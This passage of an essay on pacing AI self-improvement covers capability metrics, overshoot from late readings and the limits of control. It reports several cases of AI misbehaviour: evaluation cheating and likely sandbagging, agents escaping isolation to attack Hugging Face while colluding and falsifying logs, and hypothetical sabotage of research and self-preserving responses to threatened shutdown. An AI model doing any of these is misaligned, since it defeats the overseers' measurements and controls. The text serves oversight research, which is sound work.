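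Readings over a finite range of capability cannot establish whether growth will be singular, because that depends on how the system would improve at every higher level. Suppose capability has risen from 100 to 200 at a rate proportional to its square. If that rule continues, growth is singular. If the rate becomes proportional to capability itself above 200, growth is exponential from then on. The readings up to 200 are the same in both cases. A long run of exponential growth is also inconclusive, because the rate could later become proportional to the square of capability.

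Ord still counts accelerating growth as some evidence of an explosion, but he warns that tiny differences decide the outcome near the borderline and that real measurements are rough. Overseers should therefore not wait for proof of an explosion before switching on a governor, or treat a year without signs of one as proof that they can remove it. They need the readings for a much shorter-term forecast of whether the system could pass S(t) before the next result arrives.

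### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their current generation times, particularly for pretraining (the first large stage of training) and the later stage in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. Generation time avoids the problem of scale because a developer can measure it in days from its records, without deciding how much better the new system is. Singular growth requires generation times to shrink towards zero, so falling times would be an important warning.

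The doubling time of capability is no substitute for the generation time. Ord defines doubling time as the generation time divided by the number of doublings per generation. If every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, even though the cycle is no faster. Overseers need the doubling time to see how soon the system will reach its limit, and the generation time to see whether the cycle is getting shorter.

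Developers would need a common definition. The clock should stop when a new system starts work on its successor, which may be well before customers can use it. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that AI companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before release.

Completion dates alone could also mislead. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. If each run took six months and the runs overlapped, the generation time would still be six months. A useful report would give the start and end of each run and list the earlier systems that helped with it. Some loops, such as an AI's continual rewriting of its own scaffold, have no clear generations, so a developer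 could log the time between accepted changes instead.

### METR's task-length measure

The most widely used measure of how capable AI agents are is the 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, judged by how long people take, that an AI completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time. It then gives the AI six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve relating success to task length. If a model completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half the four-hour tasks and few of the 20-hour ones, its horizon is four hours. The AI usually works several times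 faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

A single horizon doesn't show how uneven a system's abilities are. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A governor that used only the horizon could miss a system that had already mastered the long tasks that matter most for self-improvement.

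The measure is also too imprecise to detect small improvements. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers nearly eight months of progress, while a 10% increase in horizon takes about 17 days.

METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. METR's measure is therefore better suited to a rate limit than a level limit.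 But the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

### When the tasks run out

METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. By spring 2026 it no longer had enough such tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. When Metavert checked the log on 6 October, it found no later update. For those five months, overseers who relied on the public series would have had no dependable figure for the strongest models.

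METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, making the longest tasks four times as long keeps the measure useful for only about seven more months. Timing people also becomes harder, since one attempt at a 160-hour task takes a person a month of work.

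Each change of tasks can make new measurements hard to compare with earlier ones. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old one, partly because some were no longer publicly available. A governor should require developers to keep old models available to testers, who can then run the same models on both the old and new tasks.

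Longer tasks don't guarantee that the measure tracks the right ability. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord thinks METR's measure is probably the wrong tool for tracking an intelligence explosion, because an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the benchmark, while other abilities could still lag behind.

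Results from inside companies look less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, because METR's are self-contained and a computer can score them, while real work depends on context and other people. But the internal figures also rose fast, from 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones in March.

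### Scores that depend on cheating, tools or the model's cooperation

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

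| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between them is about a year and a half of progress. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating removes several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

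METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That was a sensible judgement, but a governor is meant to catch departures from the trend, so it should not rely on the trend. The designer should fix the scoring rule before the test, when nobody knows which rule will favour the developer. If the answer still depends on how testers treat cheating, the governor has no valid reading and should withhold the next step until the testers have closed the loopholes and repeated the test.

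Benchmarks with a maximum score can become useless within months. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with its developer's own scaffold and 62.7% with the foundation's neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. With the first scaffold, even a much stronger successor could improve by only 0.1 percentage points. The 37-point gap between the two results also shows why a governor's tests have to specify the scaffold. Testers should use a fixed scaffold to compare models and the best available one to measure what the system can do.

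A model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A model that recognises a test could behave better than usual or deliberately do worse. A governor's schedule could reward doing worse, because a low score would bring permission to keep improving. Since a low score doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, testers should compare scores with what the system does in ordinary work inside the company.

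### The cost of a late reading

Even an accurate test measures the system only as it was at the time of the test. Suppose capability doubles every D days, and someone stops further improvement L days after the test. Capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D), so a system that was exactly at its limit when tested will be at 2^(L/D) times that limit.

| Ungoverned doubling time | Level after a two-week delay | Level after a two-month delay | Longest delay that keeps overshoot to 10% |
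|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.03 times the limit | 1.12 times | 50 days |
| Four months | 1.08 times | 1.4 times | 17 days |
| One month | 1.4 times | 4 times | 4 days |
| 11 days | 2.4 times | 46 times | 36 hours |
| One week | 4 times | Over 400 times | 23 hours |

With a two-month delay, overshoot is 12% if capability doubles yearly, but the system reaches four times its limit if capability doubles monthly and over 400 times if it doubles weekly. To keep the overshoot below a fraction m, the delay must satisfy:

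L ≤ D × log₂(1 + m)

To keep the overshoot to 10%, the delay can be at most about a seventh of the doubling time. METR says one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, not counting the time needed to decide what to do about the result. That might be quick enough when capability doubles every four months, but it is too slow when it doubles every month.

The formula uses the current doubling time, but overseers know only the past one. If their last readings showed a doubling every four months, they would expect a two-month delay to cause an overshoot of about 40%. If the system has since sped up to a doubling every month, it will be at four times its limit when they find out. A designer should therefore use the shortest plausible doubling time. If the delay is not short compared with that time, improvement has to stop at a gate until testers have measured the new system.

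Stopping has to include stopping internal use. If a developer withholds a new model from customers but lets it write code and run experiments for its successor, the self-improvement loop continues during the tests.

Late findings already occur. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the 16 weeks between those dates, Anthropic finished training two more models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

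### Which readings to take, and what disagreement means

Since every measure has weaknesses, a governor needs several that fail in different ways. OpenAI groups its own figures into inputs, the research process and outputs. A workable set would be:

- **Inputs:** the computing power that goes to training, experiments and AI labour. Developers can log this daily. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. Such figures give early warning.
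- **Generation time:** start and end dates for every kind of loop, including changes to scaffolds.
- **Tested capability:** results for the newest internal model on private tasks, some of them too hard for any current system.
- **Share of research done by AI:** how often agents finish real tasks without help, by length and type of task. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that run its models.

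Staff surveys are a poor substitute for the last of these. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging such effects. By October, Anthropic's staff estimated a twelvefold gain in their own productivity, while the company's capability index was rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. Both could be roughly right, since individual productivity is not the same as the speed of the whole company. METR still considered the staff polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and warned that the index might exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

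Readings can also differ because they cover different models. Fist and Khan note that one of Anthropic's system cards suggested a faster trend, while Epoch's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August. Infobae reports that METR later estimated greater acceleration at Anthropic than the company had published, because METR included unreleased models. A governor that tested only public models would be measuring a system the developer had already replaced.

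| Pattern | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs rise but tested capability does not | Extra research brings little gain | The tests have reached their maximum, or the model is underperforming | Harder tests and a comparison with ordinary work |
| Tested capability rises but AI's share of research does not | The tests don't reflect real research | The developer has not yet used abilities it could deploy at once | A trial on real research tasks |
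| Generation time falls but the gain per generation stays the same | The developer is splitting the same work into smaller releases | The loop is speeding up | Start dates for each run, and more frequent tests |
| AI's share rises but tested capability keeps its old pace | AI is doing routine work while people still limit progress | Gains will appear in the next model | Results from models still in training |

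When the readings disagree, the governor should withhold the next step until someone has found out why. This will sometimes delay a safe system, but otherwise the developer could choose the most favourable reading, and a developer whose system is near its limit has a strong incentive to do so.

For the same reason, developers should supply the records but not decide what they mean. Outsiders can do this work if they have access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From August to October, METR also examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models at Anthropic, and interviewed staff.

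But the companies kept considerable control over what METR could publish. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that removing the evidence made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said that their review did not change its conclusions, but advised the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

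McCandlish's concern is reasonable, but a governor doesn't require anyone to publish the causes of a speed-up. An outside evaluator could show the full evidence to a regulator in confidence and publish only the reading, its margin of error and whether the system is within its limit. The developer could ask the evaluator to keep technical details secret but should have no power to delay or change the verdict.

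## Keeping the limit in force as the system grows more capable

An outside evaluator's verdict has no effect if the system can defeat the governor anyway. It might break through the security around it, falsify the records that evaluators read, or persuade staff to raise the limit early. Let G(t) be the lowest level of capability at which any of these would work at date t. Control then depends on this condition:

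actual capability ≤ S(t) < G(t)

The condition is an inference from how a governor works, not a published theorem. The system has to stay within its schedule, and the schedule must never permit a system that could overcome the governor. S(t) also has to stay far enough below G(t) to allow for overshoot from late readings. If the system could reach 1.4 times its limit before anyone stopped it, and G were 200, the schedule would have to stay below about 143.

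The weakest part of the governor determines G. If a system could break out at a score of 300, falsify its test results at 240 and persuade staff to lift the limit at 200, then G is 200, and better security would not raise it.

### When the schedule needs a final ceiling

If S(t) rises without end, G(t) has to rise at least as fast in the long run. If G(t) has a maximum, the schedule needs a final ceiling below that maximum. In the table, the limit starts at 100 and rises 10% a quarter, and the governor would initially fail at 200. In the fifth column, the gap between G(t) and 300 halves each year.

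| Years from start | S(t) | G(t) if it also rises 10% a quarter | G(t) if it rises 5% a quarter | G(t) if it levels off at 300 | S(t) with a final ceiling of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 146 | 293 | 243 | 250 | 146 |
| 2 | 214 | 429 | 295 | 275 | 214 |
| 3 | 314 | 628 | 359 | 288 | 250 |
| 4 | 459 | 919 | 437 | 294 | 250 |
| 5 | 673 | 1,345 | 531 | 297 | 250 |

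If G keeps pace with the schedule, the governor can always withstand a system twice as capable as the schedule permits. If G rises 5% a quarter, the schedule overtakes it during the fourth year, even though oversight improves every quarter. If G levels off at 300, the schedule overtakes it during the third year. In that case, capping the system's capability at 250 would keep it below G throughout.

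Nobody knows G, the lowest capability score at which a model can defeat the governor, and testing can establish an upper bound on it but not a lower one. A developer can ask a red team of people and older models to try to defeat the governor. If they succeed with a model that scores 180, G is at most 180. If they fail, G could still be below 180, because they may have missed an attack or the model may have recognised the test and held back.

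A general capability score can also fail to reveal a dangerous specialised ability. Turchin points out in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (2018) that dangerous self-improvement could begin in a system that is very good at writing code but lacks general intelligence. Such a system might overcome the governor while its overall score is still modest, so a designer should set separate limits for abilities such as hacking and persuasion.

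### The breach of July 2026

External limits on current systems have already failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. The models then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, nine days after they first broke in. One of its teams had noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May.

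These agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to improve themselves, and OpenAI ran the evaluations without its full protections, including its usual monitors. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The incident doesn't show that the best available controls would fail. But G depends on the controls that are running, and developers may relax them during the tests that a governor relies on.

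METR also found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, so testing them one at a time can underestimate what they could do as a group. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, though all the falsification it saw was small in scale. Overseers who use such records to check the limit need copies that the system can't alter.

### Whether oversight can keep pace

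Slower growth gives overseers more time to raise G. Suppose they can raise it by 40 points a year, starting from 200. A limit that starts at 100 and rises 10% a quarter would pass G after three years and three months. At 5% a quarter, it would take eight years and nine months. Any limit that keeps rising by a fixed percentage will eventually pass G if G rises by a fixed amount, but a limit that also rose by 40 points a year would never catch up. The limit should therefore rise only as fast as overseers can show that the governor has become stronger.

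Oversight might also improve by a percentage if each generation of AI that passes inspection helps to inspect the next. People already depend on this kind of help. METR's investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Such help might let G rise with the schedule, but in Engels and colleagues' contests, overseers usually lost to much stronger systems, even with intermediate steps.

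Speed of response also matters. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It wants shutdown for severe problems to eventually be fully automatic. Automatic shutdown would help against systems that act faster than people, but the shutdown software would need protection from the system it controls.

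Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) gives less weight to slowness. He expects self-improvement to be fast if it happens at all, but holds that his argument would still stand if it took two years. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that if people could see the AI after one year, they might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of. They were discussing a secret project. A governor gives overseers access from the start, which strengthens Hanson's reply, but the overseers still have to recognise the danger and be able to act on it.

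Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. A parliament can delegate decisions to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the power back. If the bank understood parliament far better than parliament understood the bank, that control would weaken. Rost applies the argument to a superintelligent AI that governs people. It is also a reason to doubt that people could keep a limit on such an AI in force, because they would face the same difference in ability.

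Rost requires that overriding an authority take no more ability than the overriding body has. Part of a governor can meet this requirement. Staff don't need to understand a model's reasoning to withhold chips or cut the power, and no one has to judge anything for a chip to stop when it doesn't receive a new licence. Deciding whether to grant the licence is harder, because staff must judge tests and explanations that the system may have influenced.

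Rost also warns that separate checks can begin to fail together when they all depend on the same ability to oversee the system. If three independent checks each miss one serious problem in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same staff understanding the same report, all three could miss as many as one in ten. A governor should therefore include some checks that don't require anyone to understand the system, such as a fixed limit on its electricity use.

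A flaw can also pass from one generation to the next. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, an AI improves itself haphazardly. Each change makes it more capable, but some may alter its values, and once it is clever enough to preserve its values reliably, the altered values become permanent. A governor that checks only capability would not detect these alterations.

OpenAI's account includes a milder example. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and system settings became more frequent. Training rewarded this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to behave similarly in the later evaluations.

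If the latest approved model inspects its successor, it may share the successor's flaws. An older model from a separate line of development is less likely to share them but may be too weak to find them. It is safer to use both, and to keep earlier versions that the developer can revert to, than to rely on either model alone.

### A limit the system accepts and a limit imposed on it

If no outside limit can hold forever, a designer might try to give the system the goal of staying within its schedule. Yudkowsky's 2001 design for mature systems took this approach. Such a goal fails in different ways from an outside limit.

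| | Limit imposed from outside | Limit the system accepts as part of its aims |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Good security, accurate tests and people who will act | Aims that match what the designers intended |
| How it fails | The system passes G, or people stop enforcing the limit | Training produces a different aim, or a later change alters it |
| Effect of greater capability | The limit becomes harder to enforce | The system can keep to the limit more reliably, if its aims are right |
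| Likely warning | Attempts to evade the limit may leave traces | Perhaps none, because the system may behave well until it has a reason not to |

A limit that the system accepts is attractive because the system's growing ability would help maintain it. The system could report that it had exceeded the limit or point out a weakness in the tests. Accepting the limit requires corrigibility, which means cooperating with correction and shutdown despite incentives to resist. Rost considers it an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible if it is capable of resisting.

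Knowing a rule does not ensure that a system will follow it. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. Other agents declined, and OpenAI quotes some that refused on ethical grounds. OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public version of ChatGPT. Instructions can have a large effect, but restraint that depends on them may disappear when somebody changes them.

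An accepted limit must also survive every change the system makes to itself. Yudkowsky wants a guarantee that holds through a billion self-modifications. Nobody has a method that provides such a guarantee, and Yudkowsky thinks testing alone can't. Even if each change independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the system's aims, the chance of at least one corruption over a billion changes would be about 63%.

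External limits are therefore still needed while the system is below G, because they can catch a failure of its aims. Above G, only the system's own restraint would remain. A developer who can't show that this restraint is reliable should keep the final ceiling below G.

### Gans on AIs that refuse to create rivals

Some writers argue that an AI might hold itself back without being designed to, because a more capable successor could threaten its goals. Gans (2018) makes this argument with an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. The model has no enforceable property rights, and a more powerful agent can take everything a weaker one owns. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would want more resources, and could get them by becoming more powerful.

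Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip AI with enough metal for 100 paperclips could switch on a specialist able to seize a hundred times as much. But the specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would use everything it seized to gain still more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no metal, so it does better to leave the specialist off and make 100 paperclips.

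The paperclip AI might try to avoid this by giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had finished. It would have a reason to keep running and accumulating power, so its interests would still conflict with its creator's.

The result depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans concedes that the control problem returns if a single AI can learn and gain power while remaining committed to its original goals. Even if both assumptions hold, his AI still switches on specialists in research, because they can't seize its resources. The restraint in Gans's model would therefore not limit AI research, which is the main route to self-improvement and the activity a governor is meant to pace.

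### Salib on AIs that fear their successors

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to do without Gans's assumptions. He uses "fear" to mean that an AI acts as if it had a reason to avoid something. He argues that if people can't be sure a more capable AI will share their goals, the AI can't be sure its successor will share its own.

Copying the official goal into a successor would not ensure that it shares its predecessor's real goals. An AI trained to make paperclips might come to value bending metal into shape, because bending earned rewards during training. Its successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value that instead. Both would have the same official goal, but the first would not want the second to take over its metal. The first AI also couldn't simply copy its real goals into the successor, because training spreads them across billions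 of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

An AI's behaviour would then depend on the order in which it became able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise risk, improve itself, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve itself | Waits until it has both other abilities | Low |
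| Improve itself, recognise risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses | Moderate |
| Any order with alignment before recognising risk | Improves as soon as it can, without pausing | High |

Salib considers the first order by far the most likely, because recognising the risk seems easiest and alignment hardest. He predicts that, if AIs had any influence over it, progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability. This could give people a chance to solve alignment before AIs improve further.

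But Salib also accepts that the plateau might not appear. An AI that solved alignment would have no reason to wait. People could increase capability themselves, or use narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals to do the research. AIs that preferred restraint might still improve themselves for fear of falling behind one another, though Salib thinks they might coordinate better than people, for example by showing one another their code. An AI could also choose a safer improvement, such as running the same program on faster hardware, which Salib considers relatively low-risk but not risk-free.

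Present systems don't show much of this caution. Salib notes that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, yet later models routinely help develop their successors when developers ask. This doesn't test his claim directly, because his claim concerns AIs that decide for themselves in pursuit of their own goals. The July incident is a closer test, since the agents chose to work together. Salib expects copies of an AI to compete often, because training usually rewards each one only for its own success. But METR found that agents often ran experiments that helped the group but risked failing their own tasks. The comparison is limited because the agents were cooperating with contemporaries, not creating successors, but it doesn't support the idea that AIs will automatically distrust one another.

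The kind of restraint Salib describes could also harm a governor. He suggests that AIs might stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting their data, adding faults to their code or producing misleading results. This sabotage would slow progress, but overseers could no longer trust their measurements or decide when progress should resume.

### Turchin on slower routes and the threat of shutdown

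Turchin draws the weaker conclusion that an AI would usually prefer gradual changes to radical ones. Learning more or adding a subprogram is fairly predictable. Replacing the AI's central algorithm could bring larger gains, but the new version might crash or pursue different goals. The AI could run the new version as a separate program, but then it would have to test this "child" and be able to switch it off.

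Testing would also slow the AI down. Turchin reports that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, and expects the amount of testing needed to grow steeply as systems become more complex. But those games take only about a day on a home computer, so testing on that scale alone may not slow an AI company much.

A preference for gradual change may also allow a lot of growth. Turchin guesses that a confined AI of roughly human ability could become 10 to 1,000 times as capable by combining fairly safe improvements, even without new hardware or extensive changes to its code. He offers no measurements to support this range. If the range is even roughly right, a governor that blocked only radical redesigns would fail to prevent large gains in capability.

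The preference also depends on whether the AI is in danger. Turchin expects an AI to choose aggressive changes only under the risk of termination, and expects young AIs to face the most pressure. He gives a formula for an AI that is trying to take over from humanity. It will not attempt extensive self-improvement if:

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

Here p₁ is the AI's chance of success without self-improvement, p₂ is its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is the chance that it survives self-improvement. If p₁ is 40%, p₂ is 90% and p₃ is 40%, self-improvement gives the AI a 36% chance of success, so it does not self-improve. If overseers then announce that they will shut it down next month, p₁ might fall to 10%, and self-improvement becomes the better choice.

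The same reasoning applies to less hostile goals that the AI can't achieve after a shutdown. An AI that expects its overseers to delete it for reaching its limit has less to lose by trying to get past them. When an AI reaches its limit, a governor should therefore normally withhold the next improvement and let the current system keep working. Overseers still need to be able to shut the system down, and they should test that ability before the system is capable enough to resist.

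## Keeping rival developers to a schedule, and ending it safely

Even a governor that no AI system can defeat limits only the developer that runs it. Suppose two developers both start at a score of 100. One keeps to a schedule of 10% growth a quarter, while its rival doubles its score every year. After two years the first has reached 214 and the rival 400, and overseers have to deal with the system that scores 400. Across a whole field, the highest score anyone has reached must stay below S(t), and one careful developer can't keep it there.

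A careful developer also risks losing customers and staff to its rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

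The new rule is defensible for one company, since a pause might give the lead to a less careful developer. But it fails as a rule for everyone. If two equally advanced developers both follow it, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, however dangerous their systems are. A promise by each to pause if the other does would avoid this deadlock, but only if each can verify that the other has paused.

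A leading developer that slows down may still slow its followers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, argues this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. He thinks Chinese companies rely heavily on American methods, some public and some leaked, and also learn from the output of American models, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. As a first step, he suggests requiring American AI companies to use 80% of their computing to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half.

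Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. The growth model described earlier, with λ at 0.6, gives about 40%. But the rule fixes only the share of a company's computing that goes to research. If the company's stock of chips doubled every year, its research computing would be back at the old level within 16 months.

### Pauses and pledges in 2026

Developers paused some work in 2026, but each decided when and on what terms. After the July breach of Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable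 models. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The companies paused in response to problems rather than on a schedule, and each decided for itself when to resume. A pause at one company did not stop the others from training new models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for something closer to a schedule in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could provide the measurements that a shared governor needs, but the companies would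 still have to agree on how fast to go.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could ignore its terms. An external auditor could check whether a company had kept to a schedule, if the companies or the government set one.

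### The case against slowing down

Some critics think the danger is too speculative to justify delaying superintelligence, as the AI Futures Project proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A*. The writer Timothy B. Lee, quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, said of the proposal, "It all seems so implausible to me that I'm not sure where to start." Lee doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. He finds that people on each side hold their view so intuitively that they struggle to discuss it. Thezvi disagrees with Lee but accepts that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan.

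A schedule can partly answer this objection. If regulators set the limit above the ordinary pace of progress, it does little to slow development unless progress speeds up. The objection still applies to Plan A, which would stop research and relocate data centres before anyone had seen an intelligence explosion.

Some supporters of slowing AI also worry about the benefits that a delay would postpone. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A, calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He writes that even small doses lead to avoidable poverty and deaths. A long delay also leaves the world exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Alexander concludes that a delay of decades could be right, but not one of centuries.

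Political and business leaders have objected more bluntly. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. The delay shows that a company will sometimes wait, but Meta chose when and for how long, and its rivals did not have to do the same.

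The fear of losing to a rival country is harder to address with a domestic rule. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States might give up its lead without making anyone safer. Kokotajlo's claim that Chinese progress depends on American progress weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because Chinese companies that had caught up would no longer need to copy American ones. Plan A is meant to bind both countries at once.

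### Plan A as a schedule

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Most of the plan concerns what should continue during the delay, although Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal in July under a headline about slowing the race.

From about 2030, the two countries hold software progress nearly still and let the stock of AI chips grow, so models improve mainly because developers train larger ones. A ceiling limits how capable any model may be, and both countries raise it together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and use AIs at that level to work on alignment. Around 2040, if the countries are very certain that the AIs share human aims, they give the AIs control of a few critical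 functions, such as nuclear weapons, and later allow superintelligence.

| Period | Limit on capability | Growth of the world's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| From about 2030 | Stops just short of an intelligence explosion, then rises in both countries together | About 5 times a year until 2033 |
| Mid-2030s to 2040 | Stays at the level of the best human experts | Between 1.3 and 2 times a year from 2034 |
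| About 2040 | Ends if people are confident that the AIs are aligned | Not part of the schedule |

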